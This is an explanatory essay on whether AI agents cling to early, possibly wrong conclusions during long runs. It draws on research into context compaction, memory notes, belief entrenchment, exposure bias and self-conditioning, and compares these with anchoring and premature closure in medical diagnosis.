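# Do AI agents hold to their earlier conclusions in long runs? Evidence, and lessons from diagnostic error in medicine

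## What a long agent run is, and what doctors mean by diagnostic error

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. It reasons about what to do, acts through a tool such as a command line or a search engine, and reads the result before reasoning again. The sequence of reasoning, actions and results on one task is called a trajectory, or run, and some runs now last for days. Early in a run, an agent often has to guess, for instance at the cause of a software fault, and the text of that guess can stay in the model's input for the rest of the run. The question is whether an agent that formed a wrong hypothesis early defends it more as the run lengthens. "Defend" here describes only the agent's behaviour. The more exact term is commitment to earlier outputs, which means giving an earlier conclusion or action more weight than the evidence for it warrants because the agent has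 already produced it.

Doctors sometimes stay with a wrong diagnosis in a similar way, as two invented cases illustrate. In the first, an agent must find out why a web shop overcharges some customers. It opens invoice.py, finds untidy rounding code and writes that the rounding is the cause. It rewrites the code, but the tests still fail, so it writes that the rewrite was incomplete and extends it. Forty steps later, a log shows that the total was already wrong before invoice.py ran. The fault is in another file, discounts.py, but the agent's next note explains the log entry as a side effect of the rounding.

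In the other case, a woman arrives at a hospital short of breath, and the triage note mentions childhood asthma. The doctor hears a faint wheeze, diagnoses an asthma attack and gives her an inhaler. It barely helps, so the doctor raises the dose. Her left calf is swollen, which the doctor puts down to a sports injury. In the evening, a new team takes her over as an asthma patient. She actually has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that has travelled from her calf to her lungs.

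### The agent loop and the context

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. Ordinary software around the model assembles a prompt from instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The software carries out the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools and writes a message to the user. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

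Each query in Codex is self-contained, so anything the model is to take into account about the run so far must be in its context, the text it can see when it produces its next output. Codex therefore sends back the earlier reasoning and tool requests along with the results. It keeps the old prompt as an exact prefix of the new one to reduce cost, because the provider can reuse computation from the previous query only where the beginning of the prompt is identical. Even when a setting changes partway through the run, Codex adds a new message where possible instead of editing the old one.

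This is why the sentence naming invoice.py as the cause is part of the model's input at every step. Until something shortens the context, the sentence stays there even when a test fails. A correction can only be added further down, and the model then receives both.

### What summaries and memory files carry forward

A model can process only a limited amount of text in one query. This limit, called the context window, is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Long runs exceed it. In the tasks used in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), such as rebuilding a program from scratch, one run produces several hundred thousand tokens on average. The vast majority of popular agents handle this with compaction, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026). A model summarizes the work so far, the software discards the older text,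 and the agent continues from the summary. Compaction removes 90–99% of the tokens, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), and it can happen many times in a run. When Salle and colleagues triggered it at 160,000 tokens, OpenAI's models went through 15 to 28 compactions per run on average.

An agent can thus keep a conclusion after losing the evidence for it. After one compaction the shop agent may have only "Root cause: rounding in invoice.py. Next: finish the rewrite", without the failed tests and the awkward log entry. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) checked whether entries in 667 summaries had a source in the tool outputs or the previous summary. The summaries came from OpenClaw, a widely used agent system, working on tasks in simulated phone and web applications. Entries that recorded exact identifiers nearly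 always had a source, but up to 67.7% of those that listed work still to do had none. Min and Chen then traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them the action carried out a specific summary entry, and 25 of those entries either had no support in the tool outputs or contradicted them. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend the film titles the friend had asked for. The summary recorded the task as sending the film list, and the agent sent every title it had found.

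In the same study, only about a fifth of the unsupported entries on decisions and next steps reappeared in the following summary, and about one in twenty was still there three summaries later. Mostly the summarizer wrote new unsupported inferences each time. This is evidence against the idea that an early guess passes from summary to summary and comes to be treated as more certain. A central hypothesis that the rest of the plan depends on may well last longer than an item on a to-do list, but these figures don't show that it does.

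Agents can also repair some of the loss. Salle and colleagues found that the timing of compaction made no measurable difference to scores for the two models with million-token windows. They attributed this to the files on disk, which an agent can read again. The shop agent, for example, could rerun its tests. But an agent cannot recover text that existed only in its context, and this often includes the reasoning behind an early decision. It also cannot rely on the summary to show what is missing. In a pilot run described in *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), a summary listed ten test facts as kept but contained none of them.

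Some agents also write notes to a file that later sessions read. Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, had Anthropic's model Claude spend several days building software that models the early universe, with a progress file as its long-term memory. The file recorded failed approaches and why they failed. Without such entries, later sessions try the same approaches again, so in this case it helps if the agent holds to its earlier conclusions.

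The same kind of entry does harm when the conclusion was wrong. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online service that times out a few times because of a temporary limit on requests. The agent stores "API X failed" and stops calling the service, so it never sees the result that would prove the note wrong. In the paper's account, an ideal memory would store the probability of every hypothesis about the service, given all observations and actions so far. Most memory systems store only the most likely hypothesis, so the agent needs entirely new evidence to recover the others.

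Doubt can disappear from the wording as well. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, found that two commercial memory products turned a passing remark about a colleague's promotion into a flat statement of the colleague's access rights. In a separate test, Kwon placed a false claim about those rights directly in the prompts of five models. When the claim was phrased as fact, each of the five models approved 81% of unauthorized requests. When the word "probably" was added, two models approved none and the other three approved between 24% and 40%. The scenarios were small and hand-built.

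A note can also be correct when the agent writes it but become wrong later because the facts it was based on have changed. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) tests storing each verdict together with a record of what it depends on. In the main experiment, this was nearly as safe as rechecking everything and required 37% fewer checks.

### The medical terms

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality defines diagnostic error as the failure to establish an accurate and timely explanation of a patient's health problem, or to communicate that explanation to the patient. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, settled on this definition in 2015. It covers diagnoses that are wrong, missed or late. The agency warns that "accurate" and "timely" have no fixed standard, and that people usually judge whether an error occurred after they know how the case ended.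 Asthma was a reasonable first guess for the breathless woman, but someone who has read the scan report will find it hard to say when it stopped being reasonable. Someone who knows that the fault was in discounts.py has the same trouble judging the agent.

Several terms describe how such errors happen. Anchoring means adjusting too little from a first impression. In this case, the anchor was the triage note. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) lists the diagnosis suggested at triage among the things on which emergency doctors anchor. Confirmation bias means then looking for evidence that fits the diagnosis and explaining away evidence that does not, like the swollen calf.

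Anchoring and confirmation bias can end in the same wrong diagnosis. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, argue that the final answer alone cannot separate them and that researchers should look at which tests the doctor orders. A doctor with confirmation bias orders tests that would support asthma and omits the scan for a clot. The scan is a discriminating test, meaning that its expected result differs between the competing hypotheses. Prakash, Bihari and colleagues (2017), in *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, looked for bias more directly by rating junior doctors in simulated emergencies. One sign of confirmation bias on their rating form was keeping a diagnosis after a nurse or the patient had hinted at another.

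Premature closure is accepting a diagnosis before adequately checking it against alternatives. Many writers count it as a bias. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) disagree and treat it as a result of the confidence that a misleading early clue creates. They tried to observe it directly by timing 58 medical students as they read cases. When a misleading detail came at the start, the students read faster (0.44 seconds per word instead of 0.49) and made more mistakes. That fits premature closure, but the researchers had told the students to work fast, and the paper concedes that confirmation bias could produce the same pattern.

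In diagnostic momentum, a diagnosis gains acceptance as it passes from one clinician to the next, without new evidence. Kshatri (2026), in *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition*, points out that emergency doctors have to use provisional labels because treatment cannot wait for every result. The danger is that they pass on the label without the word "provisional", and the ward receives a conclusion when it should have received a list of possibilities. One of Kshatri's examples is "anxiety", which can hide a pulmonary embolism. A safer note would mention that the pulse is still fast and that nobody has fully excluded a clot. An agent's summary is also a handover note, and Liao and colleagues make nearly the same complaint about memory systems as Kshatri makes about wards.

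Medicine is a useful comparison because evidence arrives in sequence, doctors record their first impressions, and cases pass from one doctor to another. The comparison may mislead because doctors get tired and have reputations to protect, while a model's earlier text can influence its next output without either factor. Researchers can also delete an agent's first guess and run the same case again, which they can't do with a doctor.

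### Three claims about long runs

Discussions of long runs often merge three claims that need separate evidence. One is that accuracy falls in long contexts. *Slipstream* (2026) cites tests in which accuracy dropped by 13.9% to 85% even though the context still contained all the relevant information. The shop agent might overlook the log entry just because there is so much other text around it. It would then be as likely to overlook evidence for its hypothesis as evidence against it, and it would not matter who had proposed the hypothesis.

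Long tasks can also fail mainly because of poor early choices, rather than length itself. The experiments in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) used questions that a model answers by following links through a network of facts. When the model stayed the same and only its planning method varied, most of the decline on longer problems came from short-sighted choices near the start. The model didn't have to defend those choices for them to do damage, because every later step began from the wrong place.

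A different claim is that past errors lead to new ones. In self-conditioning, a model makes more errors when its context contains its own past errors. In a simpler case, the agent carries a wrong value into later work. In one of Kwon's tests, a wrong subtotal inevitably made all five later totals wrong, because the models had no source left to recompute it from. Nothing in the context contradicted the subtotal, so the models were not defending it against evidence. Kwon also gave three of the models a false memory about access rights, together with an official directory that contradicted it. They followed the directory and granted no access they should have refused. This was an easy test, because the directory was designed to be reliable and was clearly the better authority, but it shows that an error can spread through a whole run even if the model would drop it as soon as it saw contrary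 evidence.

The remaining claim, commitment, is that an agent keeps to a conclusion more than later evidence against it warrants. Steady behaviour is not enough to establish this. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) use the term premature commitment for early settling that prevents useful revision. To look for signs of settling inside the model, they ran 100 questions ten times each and compared the model's internal activity across the runs. When that activity was more similar at the fourth step, the runs varied less in length (a correlation of −0.35). Much of this link came from runs having retrieved the same documents, and the model's activity looked as settled on questions it consistently got wrong as on those it got right. Mehta and Datta also note that their design does not observe an agent revising its conclusion within a run.

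For the shop agent, a better test would show the log entry to two other copies of the model, one given the rounding hypothesis as a colleague's and one given no hypothesis. If both name discounts.py while the original agent keeps rewriting invoice.py, the agent's own earlier text is probably the reason. Showing the same log entry at step 10 and at step 200 would test whether a long run makes this worse. Both tests need a standard for how much the entry should have changed the agent's conclusion, since it is sometimes right to carry on after a single odd result.

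## When keeping to an earlier conclusion is rational and when it is an error

Probability theory supplies that standard. Suppose the shop agent reads invoice.py and gives its rounding hypothesis, H, a probability of 0.70, or odds of 7 to 3. Under Bayes' rule, each new finding multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the finding if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. The agent rewrites the rounding code and the tests still fail, a result that is four times as likely if H is false. The odds drop to 7 to 12, a probability of about 0.37. The log entry is a separate finding that is also four times as likely if H is false, so the odds drop to 7 to 48, a probability of about 0.13.

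An agent should keep a better-supported hypothesis when the evidence against it is weak. If it starts at 0.95 and then sees a result that is only twice as likely under the alternatives, it should still give H about 0.90. Even at 0.37, H can be the best single candidate, because the remaining 0.63 may be spread over half a dozen other files. It can also be worth running a ten-second check of H before an hour-long check of a likelier cause. Someone who sees only that the agent kept working on invoice.py therefore can't tell whether it made a mistake. The same is true of the doctor who gives the breathless woman a second dose from her inhaler.

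### Counting a claim more than once

Suppose that the agent writes twice more that the rounding is the cause, and treats each restatement as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. The odds are then nine times too high, at 63 to 48, and the probability is about 0.57. The agent has read the same test results and log entry, but now rates H as more likely than not. The correct ratio for a bare restatement is 1, because the agent, given what it had already read, would have written the sentence whether or not H was true.

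Each further restatement multiplies the odds by 3 again, so after k of them the odds are too high by a factor of 3 to the power k:

| Restatements counted as evidence | Probability of H after the two contrary findings | Contrary findings needed to bring H below 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 5 |
| 10 | over 0.999 | 9 |
| 20 | over 0.999 | 17 |

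An agent that restates its diagnosis every ten steps will have restated it 20 times by step 200. It would then take 17 findings as strong as the log entry to bring H below even odds, when one should be enough. An agent that made this error would defend an early guess more strongly as the run went on, even if the evidence stayed the same.

This growth occurs only if the agent counts every repetition as new evidence. If it counts its claim only once, when it settles on H, the odds stay too high by a constant factor, which a little more contrary evidence outweighs. That would look like choice-supportive bias, greater confidence in an option because one has already chosen it. An agent can also misjudge the evidence itself by explaining the log entry away. It then gives the entry a ratio of 1 instead of one quarter, and its belief stays too high regardless of how often it has restated H. An experiment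 on run length therefore has to vary the number of restatements while holding the evidence constant.

After compaction, the note "Root cause: rounding in invoice.py" may be the only remaining trace of code that the agent read, so the agent should give the note as much weight as that code deserved. A copy of the note in the next summary adds no further evidence. If the agent redoes a calculation from scratch and gets the same answer, that is partly new information, because the answer could have come out differently.

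### The martingale property and the Martingale Score

In a real run, nobody knows the true likelihood ratio of a log entry. But one requirement holds whatever the ratios are. The direction of a belief update should not be predictable from the prior, the belief held before it. This is the martingale property. If b is the current belief and Δb the next change in it, the expected change is zero at every starting point:

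E[Δb | b = p] = 0 for every p between 0 and 1

The shop example follows this rule. Suppose the tests fail with probability 0.2 if H is true and 0.8 if H is false, which gives the ratio of four. An agent that gives H a probability of 0.70 should expect a failure with probability 0.38, which would lower its estimate to 0.37, and a pass with probability 0.62, which would raise it to 0.90. The weighted average of the two outcomes is 0.70 again. If the agent expected its estimate to rise on average, it should already have raised it.

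*Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) puts the property in medical terms. Once a doctor has taken a test result into account, the estimate of the patient's risk should not tend to keep moving in the same direction. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) uses the property to define what a Bayesian model would do with the examples in its prompt. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies it to a sequence of the model's own answers, where the model's belief should not shift systematically as it conditions on them. This generalizes the rule that a bare restatement has a likelihood ratio of 1.

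He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a measurement. They recorded beliefs before and after steps of reasoning and fitted a straight line through the updates:

Δb = β₀ + β₁b + ε

The Martingale Score, M, is the estimated slope β₁:

M = Σ(Δbᵢ − mean Δb)(bᵢ − mean b) ÷ Σ(bᵢ − mean b)²

For a Bayesian reasoner, the expected score is zero. A positive score indicates belief entrenchment, the paper's term for high beliefs rising more, or falling less, than low ones. A negative score means beliefs tend to swing back, as they do when a reasoner overreacts to each new piece of data.

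The experiments covered six models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models forecast real events, judged contested opinions from a Reddit forum, and decided whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper. They either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves, with various instructions about how open-minded to be. GPT-4o acted as judge and assigned a probability to the answer after each step. With step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and instruction. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for opinions. At a score of 0.103, a belief of 0.9 gains about 0.08 more in one step than a belief of 0.1. Telling the models to think critically barely lowered the average score, from 0.075 with no instruction to 0.072.

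Entrenchment was also associated with less accurate forecasts. He and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 0.25 for someone who always answers 0.5. Set-ups with a Martingale Score near zero did slightly better than 0.25, and set-ups with one near 0.04 did worse. The researchers acknowledge that they did not establish such a link for the paper decisions.

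These results fit the double-counting account, but they also fit other explanations. The models received no new evidence as they reasoned, but a model that starts with a cautious answer and becomes more confident as it works out what it already knows would also score above zero. The judge also gave its own probability as an independent observer, so the score partly reflects how persuasive the text was.

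When new evidence arrives, the sign of the score can reverse. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026), five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, planned chemistry and protein experiments over ten rounds, choosing a batch of candidates in each round and receiving the measured results. Their scores were negative at every step, whether or not the prompt revealed the chemistry. Their beliefs moved about three times as far at the first update as at later ones and showed no sign of entrenchment by the end, although ten rounds is short for an agent run.

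Akke and colleagues also found a flaw in the original score. Any measured belief contains some noise, and a reading that is too high by chance will usually be followed by a lower one, so even a rational agent appears to overreact. In a simulation of such an agent, the uncorrected score was −0.035. Their correction, which uses the belief from one step earlier to cancel the noise, brought it to +0.002. The five models still overreacted after the correction. Because the noise lowers the score, it can't explain the positive scores in the earlier study. Both the correction and this last argument assume that the judge's errors at different steps are independent, which is doubtful when one judge rates a whole chain of reasoning at once.

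In the same experiments, the models' choices changed less than their beliefs did. The models kept proposing candidates similar to those already in the context, even though they mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning traces. Akke and colleagues then removed the list of past results from the prompt. The agents still had a statistical tool that used the data, with some of its filters switched off, and they moved to less certain parts of the search space. An agent can therefore stay near its earlier actions while its stated beliefs follow the evidence, so judging it by its actions alone would overstate its commitment to a hypothesis.

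### Learning to continue a text

An agent might also keep to an earlier conclusion because of how language models are trained, without weighing any probabilities. A language model first learns to predict the next token in text that people have written. A bug report that names the rounding as the cause usually goes on to treat it as the cause, because its author had reasons for naming it. After the agent's sentence about invoice.py, a plausible next paragraph therefore interprets the log entry as consistent with that cause. Each restatement makes the document look more like the work of an author who is sure of H, so the tendency to keep to H could grow as the document gets longer. But people also admit errors in their debugging notes, and a string of failed tests makes such an admission a more plausible continuation. This mechanism alone does not determine which tendency is stronger in a long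 run.

The crudest form of persistence is copying earlier choices, which small models do more as those choices are repeated. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Google's Gemma 2 models a choice of ten buttons with unknown rewards, after a history in which one button recurred up to 100 times. The model with 2 billion parameters pressed the most frequent button 96% of the time, regardless of its reward, and became more certain as the repetitions increased. The model with 27 billion parameters did so only 14% of the time and became less certain. However, it settled too early on the best button it had tried, and with 20 buttons to choose from, it left more than half untested. An agent that behaves like this can persist with a poor choice because it never collects the evidence against it.

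Training on the work of mediocre agents may discourage a change of course for another reason. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a card game in which the best strategy needs three correct moves in a row. A model trained on random players' games learns that the first move usually ends badly, because random players rarely complete the sequence. It then avoids that move even though it could complete the sequence itself. Undoing the rewrite and tracing the total from the beginning might be a similar strategy for the shop agent. If so, the agent would keep patching invoice.py even without overrating H.

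### Exposure bias

During this first stage of training, the model always predicts the next token from text that someone else wrote. In use, it continues text that it wrote itself. The difference between the two is called exposure bias. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, set out how it could make errors accumulate. One mistake makes the context less like the training text, the model handles the unfamiliar context less well, and the next mistake takes it further away. If ε is the average error per step on human-written contexts, the total excess error R over T steps lies between two bounds:

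Tε ≤ R ≤ T²ε

At the lower bound, errors don't cause further errors, and a run ten times as long has ten times the error, compared with a hundred times at the upper bound. Arora and colleagues measured growth close to the upper bound in GPT-2, an early and small OpenAI model, on passages of up to 512 tokens. They used another copy of GPT-2, with extra training on Wikipedia articles, as the standard for correct text. The errors are therefore departures from that copy's predictions, and we can infer little from them about wrong conclusions.

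Other results suggest that a model's errors do not compound much. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) replaced the model's own opening with genuine text and had the model continue from there. If errors compounded, the replacement should have helped more as the opening grew longer. But the replacement changed most quality scores by less than 1%, with no clear increase between 20 and 60 words. The model also recovered when the researchers shuffled the words of the opening.

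The quadratic bound is also less general than it seems. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied imitation with logarithmic loss, the penalty normally used to train language models. They proved that the shortfall need not grow with length if the expert is deterministic, the total reward has a fixed range, and the learner uses the same parameters at every step. If the expert acts partly at random, as human writers do, and rewards add up over the steps, the shortfall can still grow quadratically. The growth is linear under a condition that resembles being able to recover from a single wrong move.

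Exposure bias predicts that in long runs, errors of every kind become more common after the first one, which is also the pattern in self-conditioning. But exposure bias doesn't explain why the errors would favour H. An agent in an unfamiliar context could just as easily drop a correct hypothesis without good reason.

### Mistaking an action for an observation

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) offer an explanation in which the agent does favour its own claims. Their simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of these choices, which do not show what the expert knew. The model correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

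Now the model itself has to choose, without any information about where the prize is. It picks at random and gets box 1. That choice becomes part of its context, and in every record it was trained on, box 1 held the prize whenever it was chosen. The model therefore predicts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

The remedy is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, something it set from outside, which reveals nothing about the hidden facts behind an expert's choice. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the result. The two updates differ by one term:

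Treating the action as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

Treating it as an intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The extra term, P(a | θ), causes the double counting in the shop example, but including it is sometimes legitimate. For example, a ward doctor can reasonably take the word "asthma" in a patient's notes as evidence, because the colleague who wrote it had examined the patient. The colleague learns nothing new by rereading it. A model that has learned from other people's notes may treat its own notes as new evidence, as the ward doctor treats the colleague's.

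Ortega and colleagues also simulated a choice among five slot machines over 20 rounds. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best machine pays out 75% of the time, the others 25%. Under the mistaken update, choosing a machine multiplies the odds that it is the best one by 6, and a failure to pay divides them by only 3, so a losing choice still doubles them. Two of the three runs shown with this update settled on a wrong machine, and one of them chose it 19 times out of 20. All three runs that treated actions as interventions ended up mostly choosing the best machine.

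This is the clearest prediction that commitment should grow with the length of a run, since every further action or restatement adds weight to the earlier conclusion. But the delusion has little effect when observations reveal the hidden fact almost completely, because they outweigh the agent's own actions. We should therefore expect an agent to drop a wrong guess quickly if a test identifies the faulty file, and to keep it longest when the results are ambiguous. The contrast between reasoning without new evidence and experiments with measured results fits this pattern, though the two studies also differ in models, tasks and scoring.

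Douglas and colleagues give the example of a language model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In the text it learned from, people who named an author usually knew the name, so the model can treat its own guess as evidence that Maxwell is the author and build further claims on it. A larger model trained on more of the same text would have the same problem, because it would learn more accurately that people who name an author are usually right.

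### What reinforcement learning could change

These accounts describe a model that has only learned to predict text. Developers now train agents further with reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks and training makes the outputs from successful attempts more likely. An agent that defends the rounding hypothesis to the end fails to fix the shop's overcharging, so it earns no reward, however coherent its notes are. Agents also train on contexts they wrote themselves, which reduces the mismatch behind exposure bias. Because the training data now includes their guesses and the outcomes, they can learn that a guess is weak evidence.

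Douglas and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting with a fixed number of steps and a reward at the end, repeatedly retraining an agent on its own actions eliminates the delusion and, in the limit, leads to the best possible strategy. Experiments with small models in simple games agreed with the theory. Feedback from the environment is essential. If a model's output is only added to the next training corpus as more text, Ortega and colleagues expect training to confirm the model's delusions.

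There is less evidence on language models. When Schmied and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the button task, the share of choices that copied the most frequent button fell from 70% to 35% after histories with up to ten repetitions. But the share stayed high after many repetitions, the case that matters for long runs. In their Martingale Score experiments, He, Shirado and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, was significantly less entrenched than the other models. But they did not study this kind of training systematically, and one model can differ from the rest for many reasons.

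Reinforcement learning could also teach agents to keep to their first conclusion. If an agent's first guess is right in most training tasks, it may get more reward by continuing with that guess than by reconsidering it after every failed test. The same habit would then make it fail tasks where the first guess is wrong. Training runs may also be much shorter than the runs people later ask for, in which case the agent gets no practice with a context that contains days of its own notes.

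## Experiments that change what a model sees of its past errors

Researchers can test how a model's own notes affect its later work by rewriting the notes and letting the model continue. If the model does better with corrected notes than with faulty notes of the same length, the errors caused the worse performance. Most of these experiments use short, artificial tasks, because researchers can plant an error only where they know the right answer.

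### A running sum with planted errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested models on a long task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user names a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after those two turns is 57. Even so, by turn 15 the best model in the first experiment, Alibaba's Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

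Some of this is unavoidable, because every turn is another chance to make a mistake. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of making a mistake in its first 69 steps. But the accuracy of single turns also fell as the runs went on. A turn counts as correct if the model changes the total by the right amount, even if the total it started from was wrong, so an early mistake carried into later totals isn't counted again.

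A model's accuracy on a single turn could fall during a long run because the context is longer or because it contains mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and compared accuracy at turn 100. If all the earlier replies are correct, any loss since turn 1 comes from length. Since the length at turn 100 is always the same, any further loss as the share of wrong replies rises comes from the errors.

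Both effects appeared. On a fully correct history, larger models did better at turn 100, and the largest ones, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect. But these models also got steadily worse as the number of planted errors increased, so scale did not remove self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model pick up a task from examples in its prompt. A history full of wrong totals would then act as a set of examples of getting totals wrong. This resembles exposure bias, except that here the researchers planted the errors and controlled their number.

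The models in these tests answered directly. Qwen3 can also run in a thinking mode, which was trained with reinforcement learning and writes out reasoning before each answer. In this mode, its accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the model to produce correct results instead of likely continuations, or that the model may have started afresh each turn because the software deleted its earlier reasoning. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The difference matters for agents such as Codex, which sends earlier reasoning back to the model and so would lack the protection that deleting it may provide.

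A test with Google's Gemma 3 models does not settle the question. The models reasoned step by step because they were prompted to, and they stopped unless their earlier reasoning stayed in the context. When the history contained artificial reasoning, some of it wrong, they still self-conditioned.

Sinha and colleagues also tried two remedies. One was to show the model only its most recent turns. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters kept going for longer as this window shrank. But the running-sum task suits this method unusually well, because the last total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. If the shop agent saw only its recent turns, it would lose its old test results along with its old guesses.

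The other remedy was to tell the model to check its previous total every turn and recalculate the whole sum if necessary. This helped the Gemma models early on, but the checks filled their context and their accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly benefited and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

To see whether this happens in realistic work, the researchers read annotated records of failed agent runs. They judged that roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) resembled self-conditioning. In one of the error types they included, which is close to the shop agent's, the agent notices a failure but blames the wrong cause because of its earlier outputs. These percentages are much weaker evidence than the running-sum experiment, because nobody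 reran the failed runs with a corrected history, and an agent that can't do a step will also fail at it repeatedly.

### A second attempt at the same problem

Self-conditioning makes new mistakes more likely, but they need not resemble the old ones. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether seeing a wrong solution makes a model more likely to repeat its mistake. They gave 11 reasoning models problems from eight sets, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and a number puzzle. The models saw each problem either alone or with one or two wrong solutions, called drafts. When they included drafts, the researchers told the model to go through each one step by step, declare it correct or incorrect, and then write a correct solution.

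Accuracy typically dropped by 10 to 20 percentage points. The strongest models lost much less, though Cheng and colleagues could afford to test them only on mathematics contests. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and the small open model GPT-OSS-20B. AIME and HMMT are American contests for school students.

| Contest (problems used) | GPT-5, no draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts | GPT-OSS-20B, no draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
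|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (10) | 88.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 | 51.9 | 17.5 | 21.3 |
| AIME 2025 (13) | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |
| HMMT 2024 (16) | 76.6 | 77.7 | 76.6 | 40.2 | 13.3 | 18.0 |
| HMMT 2025 (21) | 91.1 | 84.8 | 85.7 | 58.6 | 20.5 | 24.7 |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro never lost more than four points. Cheng and colleagues kept only problems that good open models solved inconsistently, so the problem sets are small and a change of a point or two for GPT-5 means little.

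Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to test whether a model repeats the draft's mistake, since lower accuracy alone doesn't show this. In the game, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Any solution can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations at the branching points. The tree edit distance between two solutions is the smallest number of changes that turns one tree into the other, where each change adds, removes or replaces a number or operation.

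Suppose the numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 8 and the draft proposes 8 × 3 × (2 + 1), which is 72. The correct solution 8 × 3 × (2 − 1) is one change away, because only the plus sign differs. Another correct solution, (8 − 2) × (3 + 1), is three changes away. Models that had seen a wrong draft gave answers closer to it than models that had not, even when the prompt no longer invited them to reuse sound ideas from the draft. This shows that the draft shaped the new attempt, though staying close to a draft isn't a fault in itself, since the closer solution in the example is correct.

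*Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open models on multiple-choice science questions after wrong answers had appeared in the conversation, either from the user or as the model's own earlier replies. When the models answered wrongly, they repeated one of those mistakes more than 75% of the time. They also became more confident after seeing earlier answers, including wrong ones.

Contextual drag can occur when the draft comes from another model, so it is not necessarily commitment in the sense used here. Cheng and colleagues took the drafts from the three best open models on each set of problems. GPT-OSS-20B, which had some of the largest losses, was never among them, so it always read other models' drafts. In a separate test, it solved a problem, received its own answer as the draft for its next attempt, and repeated this several times. Its accuracy gradually declined, while a majority vote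 among independent attempts became more accurate with more attempts.

### Why thinking helped with sums but not with second attempts

Both studies tested Qwen3 in its thinking mode. Wrong totals did not affect it, but one wrong draft lowered the 32-billion-parameter version's score on the AIME 2024 problems from 65% to 41%. The difference in results must therefore come mainly from the tasks.

In the running sum, the model must give a new total at each turn, and a wrong total is just a number with no argument attached. The words and the dictionary are still in the context, so the model has what it needs to work out the answer again. Sinha and colleagues read the model's reasoning and found that it did not refer back to its earlier answers. A draft, by contrast, contains an answer to the same question the model now has to solve, along with a worked argument. The prompt also includes an instruction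 to study that argument first, so the model's thinking begins with the wrong solution.

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), an experiment on small programming models, supports the first part of this account. Including a model's own failed program in the context lowered accuracy by 6.1 points. Including a similar amount of code from solved examples of other tasks did not lower it, so the longer prompt was not the problem. But the failed program was both wrong and from the same task, while the examples were correct and from other tasks, so the result doesn't show which difference mattered. The drop appeared in models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and had largely disappeared at 7 billion.

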